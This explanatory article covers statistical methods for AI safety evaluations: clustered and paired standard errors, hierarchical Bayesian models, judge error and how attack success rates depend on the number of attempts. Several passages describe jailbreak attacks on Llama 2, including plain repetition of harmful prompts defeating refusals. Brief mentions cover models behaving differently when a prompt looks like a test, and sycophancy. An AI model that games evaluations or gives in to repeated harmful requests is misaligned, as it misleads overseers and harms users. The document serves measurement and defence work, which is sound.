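The mistaken figure is also wrong for an evaluator who cares only about those 400 prompts. The standard error then excludes *V* and is √(*W*/(*nK*)), or 0.35 points. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors using 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested.

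In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST calls the two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, and asks evaluators to state which one they are reporting. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Readers can't always make this calculation from published figures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report gives only the number of prompts. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced such a response (0.33% to 3.09%), but they can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

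Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose that at temperature zero the model in the example always responds unsafely to half of the borderline prompts and never to the other half. *W* falls to zero, but *V* rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The standard error is 1.5 points again, and extra responses cannot reduce it. The average may also change, in which case the evaluator is measuring a different quantity.

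### Prompts that come in families

The formula assumes that the evaluator drew each prompt independently. Many test sets break this assumption because they contain several paraphrases or translations of one request. A model that refuses the original will probably refuse most of the paraphrases, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let *s*ᵢ be the average score on prompt *i* and *s̄* the overall average. The evaluator adds up the deviations *s*ᵢ − *s̄* within each family *c*, squares each family's total, and adds the squares:

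Var(average) = (1/*n*²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*))².

If the prompts in a family tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations sum to a large total, and its square adds a lot to the variance. Unrelated deviations largely cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary variance. Kaur's rule of thumb is that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ for families of *m* prompts whose results have correlation ρ. For ten paraphrases with a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 1.9.

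Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) followed Miller's recommendations in *EU-Agent-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents break European law while carrying out harmless-looking requests. They wrote 60 requests and had a model expand them to 600. GPT-4.1 acted legally 49.5% of the time. The ordinary 95% interval ran from 45.7% to 53.2%, and the clustered one from 40.2% to 58.8%. The clustered interval is about 2.5 times as wide, so the 600 requests gave roughly as much information as 100 unrelated ones.

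The size of the clustering correction depends on the benchmark. Miller's examples use Anthropic models on general benchmarks. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has each mathematics question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

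### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Qwen3 8B (49.5% to 55.9% legal) looks clearly better than Kimi K2 (42.8% to 48.1%) on Lichkovski and colleagues' ordinary intervals, but the clustered intervals overlap widely. However, overlap is a poor test when both models received the same requests, because variation between requests widens both intervals. Pairing the results by request can remove much of that variation.

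Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and analysing the differences. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Only the prompt-level rates can covary, because the random part of one model's responses is independent of the other's. With *K* responses from each model,

Var(average difference) = [*V*_A + *V*_B − 2*r*√(*V*_A*V*_B) + (*W*_A + *W*_B)/*K*]/*n*,

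where *r* is the correlation between the two models' prompt-level rates. If *r* is zero, pairing gains nothing. If *r* is close to 1 and the two models' rates vary by similar amounts, the terms for the prompts almost cancel.

Suppose two models have roughly the variances in the earlier example, with 400 prompts and ten responses to each. Model A's observed unsafe-response rate is 2.5 points lower than B's. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for A's advantage runs from −0.4 to 5.4 points. If we use the pairing and *r* is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.05/400), or 1.1 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 4.7. With pairing, the same responses show that A is probably safer. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for tests of ability, since Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models'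 question scores on popular benchmarks.

The six invented prompts used above to illustrate the signed-rank test are an extreme case. The models' rates on them correlate almost perfectly, so pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 11.1 points to 0.5.

When prompts come in families, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the differences or bootstrap whole families. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, bootstrapped whole families to test whether further training had made a model less safe. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers that its task did not require. Kaplan paired the models' answers to each paraphrase and drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole questions. A model trained on subtly harmful medical advice turned down such offers 12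 points less often than one trained on correct advice, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17 points.

The same method can compare two conditions instead of two models. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents on 1,249 scenarios derived from 152 originals. It pairs scenarios that leave the agent no safe path with counterparts that offer one, and resamples whole originals to compute confidence intervals. Agents acted unsafely more often when they had no safe path, and the interval for the difference excluded zero for all 20 models.

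### How much of the uncertainty comes from the prompts

Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, so the choice of prompts may no longer be the main source of uncertainty in a comparison. In the example, *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.05 for a single model. For the paired difference with one response per prompt, the prompts contribute 0.04 and the responses 0.10.

In data on more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the responses usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the typical standard error of the difference between two models' scores was 6 points without pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many responses reduced it to 4 points, and doing both reduced it to 1 or 2.

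All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and how much of the variance comes from the questions rather than the responses depends on temperature. On one coding benchmark, the questions contributed more variance at temperature 0.2, while the responses contributed more at 0.8. It is uncertain whether safety tests behave similarly, because models refuse many harmful prompts every time, and those prompts add little variance of either kind.

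The formula also leaves out a larger source of error, the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 29% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses or reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. Differences between responses within a category of harm accounted for 20.8%. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

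Kaplan, by contrast, attributes only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons to the judge. But Kaplan measured one judge's consistency by having it score the same replies twice, whereas Messing estimated how much the score would change with a different judge. Messing's wider intervals suit a claim that should hold for any reasonable judge but, as Messing acknowledges, are too wide for a claim about a fixed panel.

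In a paired comparison, a judge's general strictness partly cancels because it affects both models. Kaplan relies on this cancellation when comparing versions of one model. Relying on it is less safe for models from different developers, because a judge may be stricter with one model's style of refusal than with another's.

### Means instead of ranks

Arcuri and Briand prefer ranks because a single run of a search algorithm can produce an extreme value that distorts the mean. Safety labels are 0 or 1, so no single response can distort the mean this way, and the mean is the unsafe-response rate itself. A difference in means is also easy to apply. If model A's rate is two percentage points lower than model B's, a developer can expect about 20 fewer unsafe responses per 1,000 similar requests.

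Like the t-test, Miller's intervals need only the average to be close to normally distributed, and the central limit theorem guarantees this for large enough samples of independent scores. Most evaluations have hundreds or thousands of questions, so Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation is poor for smaller evaluations.

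Means are also easier to decompose than ranks, because the variances of independent parts add. This makes it possible to separate the effects of prompts and responses, correct for families and calculate the gain from pairing.

A test on means can also be more sensitive. On the six invented prompts, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the signed-rank test. The smaller value depends on the differences being normally distributed, which cannot be confirmed from six prompts. With several hundred prompts, normality matters much less, so the case for comparing means is stronger.

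### A sample of what?

The main objection to this approach is that safety prompts are rarely a random sample. Researchers write them by hand, copy them from older test sets or ask a language model to produce them. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks they studied used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it alone. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary over repeated draws from a population, but most safety benchmarks have no defined population.

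Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A model could pass these benchmarks and still fail often in use, because its failures might all occur on kinds of request that the benchmarks almost never include. Kaur concludes that a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without a further assumption linking benchmark results to deployment. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur accepts that the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers send.

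Larger samples don't remove the bias caused by non-random sampling. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed them as if they were random samples. The error in estimated average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

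Pairing does not remove this kind of bias either. A developer might build a test from prompts that once drew an unsafe response from the old model. Some of those responses will have occurred by chance, and others will reflect weaknesses specific to that model. A new model would therefore tend to look safer on these prompts even if the two were equally safe overall.

Anthropic defends the approach by arguing only that the original conclusions should generally hold on a new evaluation with the same distribution of difficulty. This claim does not extend to everything users might ask. Zhou and colleagues accept that even this reading is an idealisation for their own data, since they took the most recent problems from a website instead of sampling them. They also report intervals for the fixed set.

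The interval still gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty in any general claim. If random variation among similar prompts could easily explain a gap between two models, the gap is weak evidence about prompts of other kinds. The minimum is rough because the formula can overstate the random variation when authors fix the number of prompts in each category of harm.

Kawano and colleagues propose replacing the imaginary population with a real one. The evaluator lists every item of interest, such as all the conversations a deployed system had in a month, and draws a sample in which each item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Weighting each result by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate for the whole list, with no assumption about where the items came from. For developers who can have people label a random sample of real conversations, this largely answers the objection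 for past use. It helps less with new attacks, because last month's conversations cannot include methods that nobody had yet tried.

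## Modelling prompts, runs and models together

Suppose a developer compares two language models on five kinds of harm, using 20 prompts for each kind. A separate test for each kind would use only 20 of the 100 prompts. A multilevel, or hierarchical, model instead analyses every response at once. It estimates how much the language models differ overall and how much that difference varies between kinds of harm. Its advocates usually fit it with Bayesian methods.

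### Two unsafe responses in fifty

One reason to use Bayesian intervals is that the normal interval for a single rate can include impossible values. If a language model responds unsafely to 2 of 50 independent prompts, the estimated rate is 4% and the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 percentage points. The normal 95% interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes negative rates.

A Bayesian analysis can start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If the true rate is θ, the probability of observing 2 unsafe responses out of 50 is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸. Multiplying by the uniform prior leaves this shape unchanged, so the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 49. In general, *s* unsafe responses out of *n* give parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 1.2% to 13.5%. This range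 is called a 95% credible interval because, given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

The choice of interval matters if the developer has set a limit of 10%. The normal interval excludes rates that high, while the posterior leaves about a 10% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. The Wilson score interval, a non-Bayesian method from 1927, also improves on the normal interval. It runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, which includes the limit.

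A posterior can also give the probability that one algorithm has a higher success rate than another, which many readers wrongly take from a p-value. In Arcuri and Briand's example, A succeeds 7 times out of 10 and B succeeds 5 times out of 10. With uniform priors, these results raise the probability that A has the higher success rate from 50% to 81%.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it at every size.

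This design favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. That match guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated language models that usually do well or usually do badly, and the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. In the example above, if the true unsafe-response rate is 4% and the evaluator tests 50 prompts, an exact calculation gives 87% coverage for the normal interval and 95% for the Bayesian one.

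In the simulations with related questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian analysis that included the families of questions had the right coverage. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test were wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions. For a large evaluation, the reason to use a more elaborate statistical model therefore has to be the other quantities it can estimate.

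### One equation for the whole evaluation

Let *p*ₘᵢ be the probability that language model *m* responds unsafely to prompt *i*, which belongs to harm category *c*. A hierarchical logistic model describes the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log[*p*ₘᵢ/(1 − *p*ₘᵢ)] = α + β_m + γ_c + δ_mc + *u*_i + *v*_mi

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Average log-odds of an unsafe response |
| β_m | How much less safe language model *m* is than average |
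| γ_c | How much riskier harm category *c* is than average |
| δ_mc | Any extra weakness of language model *m* in category *c* |
| *u*_i | How readily prompt *i* draws unsafe responses from every language model |
| *v*_mi | Any extra weakness of language model *m* on prompt *i* |

Each repeated run is a separate draw with probability *p*ₘᵢ of an unsafe response. Using log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If α is −3, an average language model responds unsafely to an average prompt 4.7% of the time. A category effect of 1 and a model effect of 0.5 raise the log-odds to −1.5, which is a probability of 18.2%. The odds ratio between models A and B on an otherwise average prompt is e^(β_A − β_B). To get unsafe-response rates, the evaluator calculates *p*ₘᵢ for each prompt and averages the results.

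The model is hierarchical because the prompt effects *u*_i come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is estimated from the data. The interactions *v*_mi and the category effects have their own distributions. Omitting both *u*_i and *v*_mi repeats the mistake of treating every response as independent. Omitting only *v*_mi assumes that the gap between two language models is the same on every prompt in a category, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted a simpler, non-Bayesian model of this type, in which each prompt had its own baseline, so a hierarchical model does not have to be Bayesian.

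Interactions can be larger than average effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six language models both directly and inside software that splits a task between several calls to the model. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one of these software set-ups lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An analysis that estimated only the average effect of each set-up would have hidden both changes.

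### Partial pooling

Suppose a language model's unsafe-response rate averages 10% over many harm categories, but in one category it responds unsafely to 4 of 20 independent prompts. The estimated rate for that category is 20% if we analyse it alone and 10% if we assume that all categories are alike. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two, and the data determine how close it is to each.

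The first step is to estimate how much the categories' true rates vary, after subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce. If the true rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a Beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 31.5 matches both and can serve as the prior for any one category. This prior has the same effect as adding 35 responses, 3.5 of them unsafe. For a category with 4 unsafe responses out of 20, the new estimate is (4 + 3.5)/(20 + 35), or 13.6%.

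With 100 unsafe responses in 500, the same prior would give 19.3%, because it adds the equivalent of only 35 responses to the 500. The prior's weight also depends on the spread of the true rates. If their standard deviation were 20 points, the prior would count as only 1.25 responses, and the estimate for 4 in 20 would be 19.4%. The logistic model makes the equivalent adjustment on the log-odds scale, and a full Bayesian fit also allows for uncertainty about the average and the spread.

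Partial pooling reduces the average error over all categories and can reduce false alarms when there are many comparisons. But a category with few prompts and a real weakness will look safer than it does in its own data. A developer who publishes the pooled estimate of 13.6% should also publish the raw count of 4 in 20.

### What the models showed on real data

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. One demonstration uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% for coding (44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, closer to the reasoning rate mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway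 between the two domains' rates and had a wide interval, because results from two domains provide little evidence about performance in a third.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional methods give too narrow a range for each domain, but they compared 95% intervals from the hierarchical model with conventional ranges of one standard error. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same data are about 44% to 50% for one domain and 83% to 85% for another, almost exactly matching the hierarchical ones. With thousands of questions, the hierarchical model changed the overall estimate but had little effect on the domain intervals.

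Their demonstration on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, used 11,650 attempts by four language models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a language model either always succeeded or always failed. A version of the statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, predicted the data better than one without task-specific rates. It also estimated the effect of reasoning effort separately for each language model and difficulty level. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but had no clear effect for o1 on hard tasks.

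NIST evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that hierarchical models gave narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, every method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the intervals were widest for a simple average, narrower after averaging repeated trials, and narrowest for the hierarchical model. NIST says that the last gain requires extra assumptions about the data. The same analysis separated variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. On two reasoning tasks, the average score was about 83%, but the language models answered individual questions more consistently when they were about tables than when they were about logical fallacies.

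Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, applied a Bayesian hierarchical model to security attacks. They ran four sets of attack prompts 25 times each on two small open language models. They grouped prompts with similar wording or meaning, gave each group one success rate, and averaged the groups with equal weight. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

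The results for one language model, Mamba-2.8B, on prompts that try to make it produce terminal control codes, depended heavily on the grouping:

| Analysis | Attack success rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval, prompts independent | 31% | 22% to 40% |
| All prompts in one group | 31% | 31% to 31% |
| Groups based on similar meaning | 26% | 24% to 28% |
| Groups based on shared words | 25% | 25% to 26% |
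| Groups assigned by people | 20% | 20% to 20% |

The grouped analyses gave much narrower intervals, although having fewer independent samples should widen an interval for new prompts. The reason seems to be that they estimate a different quantity. They average over a fixed set of groups, so their intervals reflect run-to-run chance but not the choice of groups. The human grouping gives a rate outside the intervals from both automatic groupings, so those intervals also understate the uncertainty about how to group the prompts.

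Grouping improved predictions for prompts left out of the fitting, reducing the average error by 4% to 73%. The researchers gave each left-out portion the same mix of human-assigned groups as the rest. The improvement was therefore shown only for new prompts of familiar kinds, and attackers may use unfamiliar kinds.

### The choice of prior

A prior lets the analyst influence the answer, which critics object to, but the influence is modest in the example of 2 unsafe responses in 50. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each of 100 harmful prompts, because language models tend to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or nearly never. In the example, that prior gives an interval from 0.8% to 12.2% instead of 1.2% to 13.5%.

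A confident prior, however, can change the estimate substantially. If a developer assumed a rate of about 1% and gave that assumption the weight of 200 earlier responses, the estimate from the same data would be 1.6% instead of 4%. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for this reason. Luettgau and colleagues prefer mildly informative priors and reply that an explicit prior is at least open to criticism.

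Luettgau and colleagues' own priors show why that scrutiny is necessary. In their analysis of coding and reasoning, the prior for the standard deviation between domains put 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two observed rates are about 1.8 apart. With thousands of questions, the data overrode the prior. With 20 questions in each domain, by a rough calculation, the prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together. Handling evaluations of that size is promoted as a strength of the framework. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they are plausible. That check would have shown that this prior practically rules out a gap as large as the observed one.

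The same concern applies to evidence that hierarchical estimates are stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from bootstrapping whole clusters. Stability is useful, but a strong prior would produce it even if the estimates were wrong.

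### Wrong assumptions and too few groups

A hierarchical model can give a narrow interval because its assumptions are too strong. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items to study whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Its Bayesian interval was narrower than the one from clustered standard errors. The paper attributes this partly to the assumed distribution of item effects and partly to a fast approximation that understates the chance of extreme values, neither of which is a reason to trust the narrower interval more.

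*RefusalBench* (2026) avoids the assumption by using logistic regression with clustered standard errors, which remain valid in large samples however the responses to a prompt are correlated. It also reports that prompts accounted for only 2.2% of the variance in refusals, but the share can be much higher in other evaluations. Zhou and colleagues found that problems typically accounted for about 74% of the variance in a single language model's coding results.

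The main way to address worries about misspecification is a posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one on features that matter. For safety results, a good feature is the number of prompts that get the same label in every run. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, 79.7% of problems gave the same result in all five runs. If every problem had a 50% chance of success, only about 6% would give the same result each time, so the check would reveal the mismatch. It would be less informative about new kinds of prompt, because it uses the same data as the fit.

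Comparing the predictions of rival models is a further safeguard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models that analysed five tasks independently and models that partly pooled them, then used cross-validation to choose a partly pooled model. Cross-validation identifies the best of the candidates, but that model may still fit the data badly.

Partial pooling helps when each group has few prompts, but it needs enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. An evaluation with four harm categories has only four values from which to estimate that variation. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would distinguish language models and obtained 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. A different statistical model would not make up for having so few benchmarks.

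### Checking someone else's analysis

An outsider can recalculate a normal interval from a published count. To check a hierarchical analysis, they need the individual labels, the code and the priors, and they must be able to tell whether the fitting algorithm worked. Fitting usually relies on several long chains of random samples, which should all converge to the same distribution.

The rule that Luettgau and colleagues use for equivalence can count two language models as equivalent just because there is little data on one of them. It requires only that one model's credible interval lie entirely inside the other's. A language model with 2 unsafe responses in 50 (1.2% to 13.5%) would therefore count as equivalent to one with 200 in 5,000 (about 3.5% to 4.6%), even though the first could be three times as likely to respond unsafely. A posterior for the difference between the two rates would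 show how large a gap remains plausible.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for evaluators, uses a non-Bayesian framework but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends supports Bayesian methods. It considers reporting no measure of uncertainty a much greater risk than the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. For comparing two models on several hundred prompts, Miller's paired interval is easier to check than a hierarchical model and probably sufficient. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the claim concerns particular harm categories or a small number of expensive tasks, as long as the developer also publishes the raw counts and a simple interval.

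## Asking first whether the rates measure the same thing

Paired intervals and hierarchical models cannot show whether two unsafe-response rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft find that in many published comparisons they do not. They liken this to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. With enough patients, the difference would be statistically significant, but it would not show that the new treatment is better.

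The trial goes wrong because its two figures have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number estimates, and the same results can be used to estimate more than one. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that a single leaderboard run can estimate success on the tasks as tested, success on a different mix of tasks, or the best trade-off between success and cost. The agent that ranks first on one of these may not rank first on another.

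### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be comparable and that a difference between them would support the claim about safety. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates accurately measure those estimands. The clinical trial fails the first condition even if the researchers counted every death correctly.

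To make the estimand explicit, they ask evaluators to write down a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each is. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do. For example, a developer might want to know how often a chatbot gives usable help with fraud in response to the requests fraudsters actually make, when they can use only the public website. Evaluators must also say how they combine the results of several attempts at a goal into one verdict.

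In practice, researchers use a judge in place of the success criteria and a fixed list of prompts in place of the goal distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, the same group (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) said that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is more useful to an evaluator because it sets out the conditions under which they can be compared. It relies on detailed examples from well-known studies and does not estimate what share of published comparisons fail to meet those conditions.

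### One attempt against 392

The main example is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established rival. On 100 prompts, a gap that wide would have a p-value far below one in a billion.

However, the new attack sampled eight responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings for temperature and similar controls, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack optimised its prompt over 500 steps, but only one response to the final prompt went to the judge.

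If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, this is 0.98. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 will therefore almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 attempts, though a single attempt has only a 1% chance. The figures of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give the rival attack 392 attempts too, using the prompts it produced along the way.

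They also reran the experiment to see how much the extra attempts contributed, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others. Over 49 attempts, a small chance on many prompts produces many successes. On the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt rate also rose with temperature, so the settings themselves made some difference there.

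In another experiment, they sent 160 unaltered prompts from a benchmark by Junjie Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The best of the benchmark's 17 attacks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but plain repetition appears to be a strong baseline. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may respond quite differently to repetition.

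### Which model is safer can depend on the number of attempts

Giving both models the same number of attempts makes the comparison coherent, but the result may hold only for that number. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful prompts and never with the rest, while model B complies with every prompt 10% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rate is 20% for A and 10% for B, so B is safer. With 50 attempts, the rate is still 20% for A but 99.5% for B, which makes A much safer against someone who keeps trying.

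Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower one-attempt rate was ahead by 15 attempts. They explain such changes by how the chance of success varies between prompts, which they describe with a Beta distribution. If *a* is the first parameter of that distribution, the share of prompts on which every attempt fails shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*a* as the number of attempts *N* grows. An evaluator who has made *n* attempts per prompt can therefore predict

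share resisting *N* attempts ≈ share resisting *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

For example, if all 100 attempts fail on 40% of prompts and *a* is 0.4, all 1,000 attempts should fail on about 16%, so the success rate would rise from 60% to about 84%. In their tests, predictions of the 1,000-attempt rate from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted *a* applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and prompt set. Estimating it also requires several attempts per prompt, because a single attempt on each cannot distinguish model A's pattern from model B's.

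Other ways of combining attempts measure different things. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as a success only if every attempt works, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, a prompt tried ten times has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success when one working attempt is enough, and a 0.1% chance when all ten must work.

A study that tries several attacks can report the success rate of the best single attack or the share of prompts on which at least one attack worked. If two attacks each work on a different half of the prompts, the first figure is 50% and the second is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others use it for the second. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code, so readers may not know what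 they are comparing.

### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, the comparison can fail because the prompts do not represent the harm in question. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, models complied with 31% to 52% of the "harmful" prompts without any attack, and with up to 94% in some categories, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

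Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many harmless ones. One in the adult-content category asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. The researchers also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Several of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something, such as create campaign emails, without giving the details it would need. The ratings are the researchers' own and cover a single category, but the paper gives the reasoning for each prompt, so readers can check it.

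Harmless prompts can make a cautious model look safer than a helpful one if every answer is counted as unsafe. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmless. One model answers those 20 and refuses the 80 harmful ones, while a second model refuses all 100. Both refuse every harmful request, but their unsafe-response rates are 20% and 0%, and Fisher's test gives a p-value below one in a million.

Comparisons between categories of harm have a related weakness, because benchmark prompts are rarely matched for difficulty across categories. A higher success rate for hate speech than for fraud may mean only that the hate-speech prompts were easier to comply with. The comparison would be sound if the prompts in each category came from a random sample of real use.

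### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let *t* be the true unsafe-response rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. Unsafe responses make up a fraction *t* of the total and safe ones make up 1 − *t*, so on average

observed rate = TPR × *t* + FPR × (1 − *t*).

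If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. This makes the gap look smaller but does not change which model looks safer, provided the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones. Error rates that differ between the models are a more serious problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each respond unsafely half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, and catches 90% of the second system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones. With 1,000 responses from each system, the p-value would be below one in a million, and collecting more would only make the false conclusion that the systems differ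 look more certain. A judge's overall accuracy, even calculated separately for each model, is therefore not enough to show that the observed rates are comparable.

False positives matter most when unsafe responses are rare. If 1% of responses are unsafe, the true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%, the observed rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the flagged responses are safe. If a developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only to 2.4%, which makes a large improvement look minor. If a second model also has a true rate of 1%, but the false-positive rate on its responses is 3%, it scores 3.9% and looks a third worse than the first model did at 2.9%.

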